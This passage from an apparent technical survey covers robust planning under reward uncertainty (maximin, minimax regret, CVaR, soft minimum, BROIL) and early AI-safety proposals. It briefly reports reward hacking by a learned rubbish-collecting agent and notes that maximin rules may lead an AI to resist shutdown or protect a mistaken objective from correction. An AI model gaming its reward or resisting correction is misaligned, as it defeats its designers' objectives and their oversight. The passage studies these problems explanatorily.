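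In a simple driving simulator, the apprentice learned from a "bad" expert that drove slowly, hit other cars 2.2 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. An earlier algorithm, designed to match the expert, reproduced all of this. The new algorithm drove at medium speed, hit no cars and never left the road.

The apprentice could outdo its teacher because the features already encoded which direction was better. Someone unsure whether speed is good or bad would have to include both speed and its negative as features. Any difference from the expert's speed would count as a loss on one of the two, so no policy could guarantee an improvement over the expert. If every feature has its negative on the list, the safe policy is to imitate everything the expert does, including its collisions.

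The algorithm also works without an expert, as plain maximin over the features, and in the simulator it again chose medium speed with no accidents. Avoiding a collision and staying on the road were each worth one half per step, while speed was worth between one half and 1, so a slow, careful car would have had the same lowest value as a faster careful one. Maximin alone therefore does not explain the choice of medium speed. The algorithm probably chose it because some of its weight stayed on speed.

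Syed, Bowling and Schapire encountered the same kind of tie in 2008, when they replaced the repeated game with a single linear program. On a grid of 48 by 48 squares with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds, while the quickest version of the older algorithm took about 19 minutes. But it learned less from a mediocre expert, such as one that always drove at top speed and often crashed. No apprentice can beat that expert on speed, so the worst-case improvement is at most zero, and nothing in the linear program favours a policy that also avoids crashes. When Syed and colleagues drew the true weights at random, its policies had an average value of 8.84, compared with 9.83 for the older algorithm and 8.25 for the expert. A natural remedy is to choose among policies with the same worst case by a second criterion, such as the average over the features.

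### Why regret is harder

For a finite list of reward functions, minimax regret is only slightly harder to compute than maximin. The computer first finds the best achievable value under each reward function, then solves a linear program that minimises the largest shortfall from these values. In the workshop example, the best values are 10 and 9. The minimax-regret policy achieves 5.5 and 4.5, so its regret is 4.5 under each reward function. Under this policy, the robot leaves with probability 1/11 at each step.

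A polytope of reward functions changes this. The adversary now picks a reward function together with a rival policy that does well under it, so as to maximise:

**(rival's occupancy − agent's occupancy) × reward**

When computing minimax regret, both the rival's occupancy and the reward are unknown, and multiplying them makes the problem non-linear. With maximin, the adversary only has to minimise a linear function, which a linear program can do. Regret is a convex function of the reward, meaning that its graph bends upwards, so its maximum can be at any corner of the polytope of candidate rewards. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. They also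 gave algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions, and the problem is easy when the polytope has few corners.

Working backwards from the last step, the usual shortcut in planning, doesn't help when the reward function is fixed but unknown. Regan and Boutilier explain that it would let the adversary choose new rewards at each step. The same action in the same state could then earn a high reward when the rival takes it and a low one when the agent takes it a moment later.

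They instead use *constraint generation*, which resembles the double oracle. A linear program finds the policy with the least regret against a short list of adversarial choices, each consisting of a reward function and a rival policy. A second program searches the whole polytope for the choice that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is higher than the regret the first program found, the new choice goes on the list and the process repeats. Otherwise the policy is optimal.

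Suppose the robot's reward function can be any weighted average of objectives 1 and 2, and the list starts with objective 1 paired with the rival policy "stay for ever". The first program returns staying. The second finds that, under objective 2, leaving at once is better by 9. Once objective 2 and leaving at once are added to the list as a pair, the first program returns the policy with a regret of 4.5, and the second finds no pair that gives it a higher regret.

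The second program is the slow part because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. In 2009 exact answers were feasible only for small problems. Letting those variables take fractional values made the search much faster, with an average error well under 10% in Regan and Boutilier's tests.

### Policies that are best for some reward

The rival policy in the worst case is always *nondominated*, meaning it is optimal for at least one reward function in the polytope. (Levi's concept of E-admissible options, which are best under at least one probability distribution, is the same idea.) Given a list of all the nondominated policies, the computer can take each as the rival in turn. The only unknown left is the reward, so each case is a small linear program.

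The hard part is now listing the nondominated policies, and the list can be enormous. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, divide the polytope of possible rewards into regions, each with one nondominated policy that is optimal there. The inequalities that make the policy optimal define the region's borders. Their algorithm starts in one region, crosses each border in turn, solves for the best policy on the other side, and continues until it finds no new regions. Its running time grows linearly with the number of nondominated policies, whereas the running time of an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier grew faster than linearly.

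A partial list of policies is often good enough. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), define a list's error as the most that an agent restricted to the list could lose under any reward function in the polytope. If that error is *ε*, the policy computed from the list has a maximum regret at most 2*ε* above the lowest possible. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the best policy for the reward function at which the current error is largest. In their tests, the error fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies, and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000.

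### Which question to ask next

An agent that can ask about the reward can reduce its worst-case regret. In 2009 Regan and Boutilier tested this with yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for one state and action exceeds a threshold, set halfway between that reward's current bounds. They compared two ways of choosing which state-action pair to ask about. The first picks the pair with the widest gap between its bounds. The second multiplies each gap by how often the agent's current policy or the rival policy visits that pair, whichever is more often, and picks the pair with the largest product. The second method therefore ignores rewards that neither policy collects, which cannot affect the current regret.

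They tested both rules on 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the second rule, the policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions on average, and minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100. Most of the uncertainty about the reward remained, with the gaps adding up to 67.8% of their original total. The first rule reduced the gaps to 15.6% of that total but reduced regret more slowly. Under the second rule, the agent asked no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones.

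Agents that used maximin to choose both policies and questions did worse. Except in the earliest rounds, they fell behind even on worst-case value, which they were maximising. The rewards in these experiments had separate bounds, so the maximin policy was the best policy for the lowest possible rewards. This may explain the result, because questions guided by that policy rarely explored actions with a low lower bound and a high upper one. The rival policy in the regret calculation points towards those actions.

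The difference was larger in a more structured problem with 900 state-action pairs, where a manager divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. The regret method brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions, and its questions covered only 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% for maximin. In practice, each answer would require a demanding simulation, so asking fewer questions matters more here than computing quickly.

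Regan and Boutilier generated the answers from a known true reward, so every answer was correct. A person might answer inconsistently, or confuse the reward of a state with the value of what it leads to. Such mistakes could rule out the true reward function, and the regret guarantee would then no longer hold for it.

### When the transitions are uncertain

Most work on robust planning concerns an agent that knows its reward but not how its actions affect the world. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the linear program for maximin no longer applies. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that an agent can still work backwards:

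**value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of (reward + discount factor × lowest expected value of the next state)**

The calculation takes the minimum separately for each state and action, which is correct only if the probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in another. This condition, rectangularity, is the one Epstein and Schneider required for consistent plans, and it has the same drawback here.

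Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for crossing a river and loses 1 each time it tries a bridge. Exactly one of two bridges is open, and the robot's uncertainty set contains both possibilities. The robot can guarantee a total of at least 8 by trying one bridge and then, if it is closed, the other. The smallest rectangular set containing both possibilities also includes the case in which both bridges are closed, so a robot that plans for the worst case over that set doesn't try to cross.

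Without rectangularity, minimizing worst-case regret can be intractable even over a short list of possible worlds. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* using 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a clause might be "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true". In their construction, the agent visits one state for each variable and chooses "true" or "false" there. Each clause corresponds to one possible world, in which the agent earns 1 if any of its choices satisfies that clause and 0 otherwise. A policy therefore has zero regret in every world exactly when its choices satisfy every clause.

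The same construction shows that maximin is also hard. Leaving discounting aside, the best achievable value is 1 in every world, so having zero regret is the same as guaranteeing a value of 1. Randomising doesn't help, because a lottery over solutions guarantees 1 only if every solution in it satisfies every clause. If the worlds differed only in their rewards, the problem could be solved for a list of the same length with a routine linear program.

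Researchers have mostly used approximations to minimise regret in uncertain worlds. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) samples possible worlds and minimises regret over the sample. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives an equation that computes a policy's regret step by step, and uses it to plan backwards.

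### Preparing two plans instead of one

Some users will not accept a randomised policy. A hospital may want a treatment protocol that tells staff exactly what to do, and a rescue team has to rehearse its plan. Without randomisation, computing a worst-case policy is hard even when only the reward is uncertain. For example, suppose a robot passes through a series of rooms and in each one gives a parcel to one of two neighbours, who each want as much weight as possible. The best deterministic plan splits the total weight as evenly as possible, and finding that split is another classic NP-hard problem. Tossing a fair coin for each parcel gives each neighbour half the weight in expectation, and no plan can guarantee both of them more.

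Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic, memoryless policies, but let the user prepare several. For example, a rescue team might learn which roads are blocked just before it sets out, when it can't rehearse a new plan but can still choose between two it has already rehearsed. The method looks for the *k* policies that minimise the largest regret, assuming the team picks the best of them once it knows the situation. With a single policy, this is ordinary minimax regret. In the workshop example, two policies are enough to remove all regret if the owner says which room matters before the robot starts. Extra policies don't resolve a sincere disagreement between two owners.

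The KAPS algorithm consists of two nested searches. The outer search sorts the candidate MDPs into *k* groups, and the inner search looks for the best single policy for each group by fixing or forbidding actions one at a time. To avoid checking every policy, the inner search calculates the best result achievable in each MDP separately under the restrictions so far. If even these results leave more regret than the best solution already found, it abandons the branch.

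Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with five other methods on 13 single-policy problems, allowing five minutes for each run. KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of them and came within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine, while an integer program based on Ahmed and colleagues' work did so on three. On a problem about directing a taxi, KAPS reduced the largest regret to 12.5, while the best of the other methods reached 21.3.

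Adding a second policy produced the largest drop in regret on every benchmark. In a small grid world where the agent must cross a frozen lake without knowing which of seven hole layouts is real, the best single policy had a regret of 1.00, and two policies reduced it to zero.

The machine-maintenance benchmark varies only the costs of repair and replacement, so its rewards are uncertain but its transitions are known. On all three sizes of this problem, finding the best policy for each set of costs and keeping the one with the least regret gave an optimal policy. KAPS's advantage was that it could prove this, in 9 seconds for a machine with 501 states and 18 sets of costs, whereas the integer program ran out of time. If the user had accepted a randomised policy, one linear program could have found the minimax-regret policy for those 18 sets of costs.

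## Between the average and the worst case: percentiles, CVaR and soft minimum

Maximin and minimax regret give a one-in-a-million reward function as much influence as a probable one. Averaging uses the probabilities, but it can favour a policy with a small chance of disaster because its mean is slightly better. Several criteria lie between these extremes. Each needs a posterior, usually a list of sampled reward functions, and focuses on the lower end of a policy's range of values.

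### Two policies and twenty reward functions

Suppose the posterior consists of 20 equally likely reward functions. Policy A is worth 10 under 19 of them and −50 under the last. Policy B is worth 4 under all 20, so it scores 4 on every criterion below.

The *10th percentile* is the highest value that a policy reaches with a probability of at least 90%. In finance, percentiles of this kind are called *value at risk*. Policy A reaches 10 with a probability of 95%, so its 10th percentile is 10. The disastrous outcome of −50 doesn't affect this percentile, and wouldn't even if it were −50 million.

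*CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, is the average over a chosen worst fraction of the cases. The worst tenth here contains two reward functions, under which A is worth −50 and 10, so A's CVaR is −20.

The *soft minimum* depends on a temperature, *T*:

**soft minimum = −*T* × log(average of exp(−value / *T*))**

The exponential grows quickly as the value falls, so at a low temperature *T* the worst cases dominate the average. The soft minimum approaches the minimum as *T* falls towards zero, and the mean as *T* grows.

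| Criterion | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 4 | A |
| 10th percentile | 10 | 4 | A |
| Soft minimum, temperature 100 | 6.0 | 4 | A |
| Soft minimum, temperature 10 | −20.5 | 4 | B |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −20 | 4 | B |
| Minimum | −50 | 4 | B |

A overtakes B once CVaR covers more than the worst half of the cases, or once the soft minimum's temperature exceeds about 44. The fraction of cases CVaR covers is easier to interpret than the temperature, which is in units of reward. If someone multiplies every reward by 10, they must also multiply the temperature by 10 to keep the same choices, but they can leave the fraction unchanged.

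### Maximin with a limited adversary

CVaR and the soft minimum are both forms of maximin. Imagine again that Nature responds to the agent's policy, this time by choosing weights for the 20 reward functions. Under plain maximin, Nature can put all the weight on one of them. Under averaging, it has to use the posterior. CVaR over the worst fraction *f* lets Nature raise the posterior probabilities, but none by more than a factor of 1/*f*:

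**CVaR = the lowest weighted average value, over all weights no larger than posterior probability / *f***

To see why, suppose one reward function has some weight while another, under which the policy does worse, is still below its cap. Nature can lower the average by moving weight from the first to the second. The average is therefore lowest when Nature fills the reward functions to their caps in order, starting with the one under which the policy does worst, until the weights add up to 1. The filled reward functions make up a fraction *f* of the posterior, so the result is the average over the worst fraction *f*. (If the last one is only partly filled, only that share of it counts.) For policy A and the worst tenth, each cap is 0.5, so Nature puts half the weight on −50 and half on 10, which gives −20.

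CVaR is the mean when *f* is 1, because Nature cannot change the weights, and the minimum when *f* is 5% or less, because Nature can then put all the weight on the disaster.

CVaR is Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula with a particular set of distributions. By the minimax theorem, the policy with the highest CVaR also maximises the average under some fixed weights within the caps. An agent that maximises its average over the worst tenth therefore behaves like one that maximises expected reward under a distorted posterior, in which no reward function is more than ten times as probable as the evidence suggests.

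For the soft minimum, Nature may choose any weights, but it pays for departing from the posterior. The payment is *T* times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average of log(new weight / posterior probability) under the new weights:

**soft minimum = the lowest, over all weights, of (weighted average value + *T* × divergence from the posterior)**

The proof takes a few lines. Write *S* for the soft minimum, and *p* and *v* for the posterior probability and value belonging to each reward function. Define special weights *w*\* = *p* × exp((*S* − *v*)/*T*), which add up to 1 by the definition of *S*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for any other weights *w*,

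***v* + *T* log(*w*/*p*) = *S* + *T* log(*w*/*w*\*)**

Averaging both sides with the weights *w* turns the left side into the quantity that Nature is minimising, and the right side into *S* plus *T* times the divergence of *w* from *w*\*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when *w* equals *w*\*, so the minimum is *S*.

At a temperature of 10, Nature raises the weight of A's disaster from 5% to about 95.5%. The weighted average falls to −47.3, and the penalty for departing from the posterior adds 26.8, which brings the total to −20.5. At a temperature of 100, the penalty is so steep that Nature raises the weight only to 8.8%.

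CVaR is less sensitive than the soft minimum to very unlikely disasters. Suppose a policy is worth −1,000 under a one-in-a-billion reward function and 10 under all the others. CVaR over the worst tenth gives the disaster a weight of at most one in 100 million, so the score stays just below 10. The soft minimum at a temperature of 10 is about −793, and making the disaster a thousand times less likely would raise it by only 69. So the soft minimum can behave much like maximin when the stakes are large compared with the temperature, and an improbable strict theory can still dominate the choice. A large enough loss will also dominate CVaR, whatever the fixed cap on its weight.

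### Why percentiles are hard to optimise

To maximise the 10th percentile, the agent can ignore up to a tenth of the reward functions and apply maximin to the rest. Once the ignored functions are chosen, finding the policy takes one linear program. Choosing them is the difficult part. With 20 reward functions there are 190 ways to ignore two, but with 2,000 there are more than 10²⁸⁰ ways to ignore 200.

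Percentiles also penalise hedging. Three policies like A, each with its disaster under a different reward function, all have a 10th percentile of 10. If the agent picks one of the three at random, its expected value is −10 under three of the reward functions and 10 under the other 17, so the 10th percentile falls to −10. Yet the worst case improves from −50 to −10, and CVaR improves from −20 to −10. A search that improves a policy in small steps can therefore get stuck, because the mixtures between two good policies may all score badly.

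In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) studied percentile criteria for several kinds of uncertainty and found that some versions can be solved efficiently, while others are "highly intractable". The problem is NP-hard when the distribution over rewards is arbitrary. Software can still try to solve it by using a yes-or-no variable for each sampled case to record whether the policy may fall short in that case. In *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019) used this approach for problems with both uncertain costs and uncertain transitions.

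Their application also shows why someone might want a percentile. An aid agency has to decide how much food and medicine to order during a long emergency such as a famine. Minimising a percentile of its costs means finding the ordering policy that needs the smallest budget to cover the expected cost with, say, 90% probability. An agency that has to request a fixed budget may find that figure more useful than an average over the worst tenth.

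The problem becomes easy when the uncertain rewards follow a joint normal distribution and the transitions are known. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so it is normally distributed too, and

**10th percentile = mean value − 1.28 × standard deviation of the value**

The standard deviation is a convex function of the occupancies, so for percentiles up to the 50th, a search can't get stuck on a lower peak of the right-hand side. Maximising it is a *second-order cone program*, which is slightly more general than a linear program but can also be solved efficiently with standard software. Above the 50th percentile, a larger standard deviation raises the right-hand side instead of lowering it, so the right-hand side can have separate peaks.

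Real posteriors are often far from normal. Policy A's value has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 13.1, so the normal formula puts its 10th percentile at −9.8, when it is actually 10. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, consider an agent that knows only the means and covariances of the rewards and plans for the least favourable distribution that fits them. This is also a second-order cone program, but with a larger multiplier on the standard deviation. For the 10th percentile, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality gives a multiplier of 3, so A would score −32.2. If the agent instead considers all distributions within a certain distance of a sample, measured by how far probability would have to move, the problem again needs yes-or-no variables.

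### Why CVaR gives a linear program

CVaR depends on how far a policy falls short, so it needs no yes-or-no variables. In 2000 the mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that turns CVaR into a maximisation over a single threshold, *σ*:

**CVaR = the highest, over all *σ*, of (*σ* − average shortfall below *σ* / *f*)**

Values above the threshold count as a shortfall of zero. For policy A and the worst tenth, a threshold of 10 gives an average shortfall of 60/20, or 3, and a result of 10 − 3/0.1, or −20. Raising the threshold by 1 adds 1 to the first term. It also raises the average shortfall by the probability of falling below the threshold, and this increase is divided by *f* and subtracted. Raising the threshold therefore increases the result until that probability reaches *f*.

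The agent can now choose the threshold and the policy at the same time. Let *z* stand for the shortfall under each reward function:

**maximise *σ* − (sum of posterior probability × *z*) / *f*, subject to *z* ≥ *σ* − value, *z* ≥ 0 and the flow constraints**

Everything here is linear in *σ*, *z* and the occupancies, so 2,000 sampled reward functions add only 2,000 ordinary variables to the planning problem.

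Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, built a method called BROIL on this linear program. It maximises a blend:

***λ* × mean + (1 − *λ*) × CVaR**

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to 0 gives pure CVaR. In the example, with CVaR over the worst tenth, the blend selects A only if *λ* is above about 0.89.

The posterior can come from earlier tasks, from demonstrations, or from a reward function that a designer wrote and may have got wrong. Under each reward function, the policy's value is still an average over chance events, so BROIL protects against the wrong objective but not against bad luck. Averaging over chance events also keeps the calculation manageable. On a grid of 3,600 squares, the linear program took about two minutes on a laptop, while an earlier method for CVaR over chance events, with a known reward,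 took two hours on a grid of similar size.

### Old machines and red squares

In the first test of BROIL, a factory has to decide when to replace the parts of its ageing machines. Replacement is expensive. Doing nothing has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, and that chance grows with age. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions from a prior and used CVaR over the worst 1%. The policy with the best average never replaced anything, while the policy with the best CVaR sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages of ageing, and always did in the fourth. Policies between the two had a much better CVaR than the first, with only slightly lower expected value. But the worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, so another draw from the same prior could shift the result.

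In the second test, the agent saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator walked to the exit over white squares only, which suggests that red squares are worse but doesn't show how much worse. From some other starting squares, the shortest route to the exit crosses red ones. Brown and colleagues again drew 2,000 reward functions, this time from the posterior given the demonstration, and took the worst 5%. Maximising the average led the agent straight through the red squares.

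The cautious policy depended on the choice of zero point. Maximising the CVaR of the policy's value still produced one shortcut across red squares, because white squares might be penalised too and a long detour crosses many of them. Maximising the CVaR of the policy's value *minus the demonstrator's* produced a policy that avoided red squares entirely. CVaR needs a common zero point for the same reason maximin does, and subtracting the demonstrator's value provides one.

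Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with the maximin linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire, which they modified so that each feature's weight could be positive or negative. The worst-case reward function then penalised any departure from the demonstration, even one that appeared harmless from the demonstration. The resulting policy avoided red squares, but it was optimised to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of square. This made its movements so random that it did not always reach the exit quickly. BROIL had a higher mean and a higher CVaR.

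This is a fair criticism of that admissible set, but it is weak evidence against maximin, because the scores came from the posterior that BROIL had optimised for and that the maximin program never used. A closer test would apply maximin to the 2,000 sampled reward functions, which is the same as BROIL with *λ* at 0 and a worst fraction of one in 2,000.

### Learning by trial and error

A linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities, and a robot arm has neither. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to such problems with a method called PG-BROIL. It repeats four steps:

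1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same recordings under every sampled reward function.
3. Find the CVaR threshold, *σ*.
4. Adjust the policy to do better, giving extra weight to reward functions under which it scores at or below the threshold.

When *λ* is 0.5 and the tail is the worst tenth, the reward functions in that tenth get 11 times as much weight, relative to their probabilities, as the others. This takes more scoring but no additional experience for the agent.

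In one simulation, a robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey area. Crossing was slightly favourable on average, but carried a 5% chance of a very large penalty. As *λ* fell, the robot went from cutting straight through the area to going almost entirely around it. Pure CVaR (*λ* = 0) made training unstable, and the resulting policy had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one at *λ* = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from the abrupt change in a reward function's weight when it crosses the threshold. The soft minimum has no threshold, so they tried that too, but the results were similar.

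They also trained agents on people's preferences between pairs of demonstrations. Another method, Bayesian REX, used the same kind of posterior but maximised the average, which makes it the most informative comparison:

| Task | Measure | Average reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Collecting rubbish | Steps in the forbidden area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
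| Robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm | Steps in an area of unknown value | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The rubbish-collecting robot had seen only three comparisons, and in all of them the preferred behaviour coincided with being in the white area. The average reward function therefore gave about as much reward for standing there as for picking up rubbish. An agent could earn that reward while doing very little. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measured reward but badly on the true objective. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised the white area, though, so a cautious agent collected rubbish instead. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more punches than it received, while none of the five other methods had an advantage of more than 1.7.

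These gains are probably somewhat overstated. For the rubbish and Boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of *λ* they tried, but choosing it that way requires access to the true reward. The robot arm and Boxing results come from only three training runs each, and the arm's time at the target varied by about 60 steps in either direction.

### Soft maximin without a posterior

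*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) tests a softened maximin that uses no probabilities. Each agent has one objective for completing a task and another for avoiding side effects. The most successful agent transforms its score on each objective and adds the results. A gain of *x* becomes log(1 + *x*), and a loss of *x* becomes 1 − exp(*x*).

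When every score is negative, this ranks options exactly as the soft minimum does with equal weights and a temperature of 1. Because the temperature is fixed, the ranking depends heavily on the units of the scores. A gain of about 4.6 on one objective makes up for a loss of 1 on the other, but making up for a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 190 million.

Smith and colleagues compared this agent with a plain sum and with an earlier agent that first brings side effects within a fixed threshold and then pursues the task. In the two bottle tasks, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one, which either breaks or can be picked up again. In Doors it should close doors behind it, and in Sokoban it should avoid pushing a box into a corner from which it can't retrieve it. The scores are averages over 5,000 training episodes:

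| Task | Soft maximin | Threshold | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

The soft-maximin agent made fewer serious mistakes than the threshold agent while learning to handle breakable bottles, although the two differed very little after training. It failed in Sokoban, but multiplying the side-effect penalty by 10 raised its score to 10.92. The same change lowered its score on breakable bottles to 4.44, so no single scale suited both tasks. The Sokoban failure is also not robust, since *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, an earlier workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, reported a score of 11.06 at the original scale.

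The workshop paper also tested an agent that applies the exponential to gains as well as losses, which makes it a soft minimum throughout. Multiplying the task reward by 100 cut its score on unbreakable bottles from 18.07 to 1.88. Once a score is well above 1, the exponential is so flat that the agent can barely distinguish a good result from a better one.

Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent with many objectives should ask a person when the action it would choose by a plain sum is unacceptable under the softened rule and no other plan is acceptable.

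### What the posterior has to get right

With CVaR or the soft minimum, an agent's caution depends on the probabilities in its posterior. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of A's disaster, but a faulty model puts it at 0.1%. This error raises CVaR over the worst tenth from −20 to 9.4, and the soft minimum at a temperature of 10 from −20.5 to 6.6, so both criteria now select A. Maximin still selects B because it doesn't use the probability.

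A posterior from demonstrations depends heavily on how reliable the agent assumes the demonstrator to be. When Brown and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator occasionally made mistakes, their most cautious policy departed from the demonstration in one square. When they assumed a more reliable demonstrator, the policy followed the demonstration everywhere. One demonstration was not enough to tell which assumption was right.

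Sampling can also leave out rare reward functions. A sample of 2,000 has only about an 18% chance of including a reward function whose probability is one in 10,000, and reweighting the sample cannot restore one that is missing. Maximin over the same sample would miss it too. Maximin avoids the problem only if someone specifies the admissible set in another way, such as by setting bounds on each reward.

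Since 2025, researchers have looked for ways to protect against reward functions outside the sample. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's 2026 method for training language models limits Nature by *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Nature can then shift probability to rewards that were not in the data, as long as they are close to ones that were. The designer has to set the limit and decide how to measure the distance between rewards.

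## First proposals for AI safety, 2015–2020

### Harmless under every candidate objective

In April 2015 Jessica Taylor wrote up an idea from a visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The idea was to apply maximin to a set of candidate objectives, so that an AI would not do much harm by the standards of any of them. Taylor's rule picks the policy that maximises:

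**the minimum, over all objectives *v* in the set, of the expected value of *v*, given the starting information *O***

The method depends mostly on its choice of zero point. Every objective assigns 0 to the expected status quo, meaning what would happen if the AI shut down at once. Shutting down therefore scores 0 under all of them, so the best policy's lowest value is at least 0. This means the AI acts only if doing so doesn't lower the expected value of any objective on the list compared with shutting down.

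An AI can meet this condition by doing nothing, and it often will. If the list contains an objective and its exact opposite, anything that raises one lowers the other. Smith and colleagues expected a list of several dozen objectives with no exact opposites to have much the same effect, because nearly every action would score badly on at least one of them. Suppose any given action has an independent 10% chance of harming each of 30 objectives. Only about 4% of actions would then leave all 30 unharmed.

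A shared zero also doesn't give the objectives a shared unit. If an hour's work raises objective 1 by 9 or objective 2 by 1, an AI with ten hours will spend nine of them on objective 2, because it is harder to raise. Multiplying objective 2 by 9 wouldn't change the preferences it represents, but the AI would then split its hours evenly.

The AI's starting information matters because the guarantee concerns expected values. A plan might raise objective 1 by 6 and lower objective 2 by 4 if the AI is in France, but lower objective 1 by 4 and raise objective 2 by 6 if it is in Japan. An AI that thinks the two places equally likely expects the plan to raise each objective by 1. Its designers, who know it is in France, know that objective 2 will fall by 4. The AI therefore needs all the information its designers have, and Taylor doubted that they could write it all down.

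The zero point, which is the value of the future without this AI, is also hard to calculate. It depends on what people would build instead, including the chance that someone later creates a safe and beneficial AI.

### Waiting for a signal

Taylor also looked at whether such an AI could learn which objective is right. The example uses options A, B and C with their original values, (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 3). Before choosing, the AI sees a signal that points to the right objective 75% of the time, whichever objective that is. It can plan to take A if the signal points to objective 1 and B if it points to objective 2. Under either objective this plan is worth 0.75 × 5, or 3.75, while the compromise C guarantees only 3. The AI needs no prior over the objectives, only the probability of each signal under each objective. (If the signal were right less than 60% of the time, C would have the better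 guarantee.)

The AI has to commit to the plan in advance. If it applies maximin again after the signal arrives, it will take C instead, as with the coin toss between A and B.

Learning also conflicts with the safety guarantee. The guarantee requires the designers to put everything they know into *O*. But if *O* already determines what the signal will be, the signal will be the same whichever objective is right, so the AI can't learn from it. Taylor saw no clear way round this without weakening the guarantee.

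To make the AI useful, Taylor suggested adding a main goal *u* with a small weight *ε*:

***ε* × expected value of *u* + the lowest expected value across the set**

If acting can raise *u* by at most 100, and *ε* is 0.01, no objective in the set can fall by more than 1 in expectation. A larger loss would outweigh the gain, so the AI would do better by shutting down.

This doesn't ensure that the AI shuts down when somebody asks it to. Suppose people are more likely to press a shutdown button if *u* is the wrong goal. The AI can treat the button as evidence against *u* and pursue it less. But by then it may have lowered some of the other objectives, and the rule now favours raising whichever is lowest. Taylor thought these repairs could be quite dangerous. (Maximin can also give an AI a reason to protect a mistaken objective from correction.)

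### The written reward as evidence

Taylor took the set of objectives as given, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the set from the reward function that a designer has already written. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

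A robot that knows where Alice tested it can be more careful. Her tests contained no lava, so a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour. She might have intended that function and never noticed the difference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by the true objective. For each candidate reward function *r*, Bayes' rule then gives:

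**posterior of *r* is proportional to prior of *r* × exp(*βV*) / *Z***

Here *V* is the value, under *r*, of the robot's behaviour in training when it follows the written reward. *Z* adds up the same exponential for every reward function Alice could have written, so the formula compares her choice with the alternatives. The number *β* represents her skill as a designer, and when it is 0, her choice carries no information.

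Suppose the training environment has a detour over dirt, worth 8, and a shortcut over grass, worth 6 if grass is bad and 10 if it is harmless. Alice can write a reward function that leads the robot along either route, and she chooses the detour. With *β* at 1, she would do this 88% of the time if grass is bad and 12% of the time if it is harmless. If the robot started with a 50% probability that grass is bad, that probability is now 88%.

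We can split each of these candidates into two versions, one in which lava is terrible and one in which it is wonderful. Neither route crosses lava, so *V* and *Z* are the same for both versions. Each version therefore stays as likely as it was before, and the robot has learned about grass but not about lava.

Computing *Z* exactly is impractical because every term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One estimates *Z* from a sample of reward functions. The other treats the robot's training behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it *β* times, and applies a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

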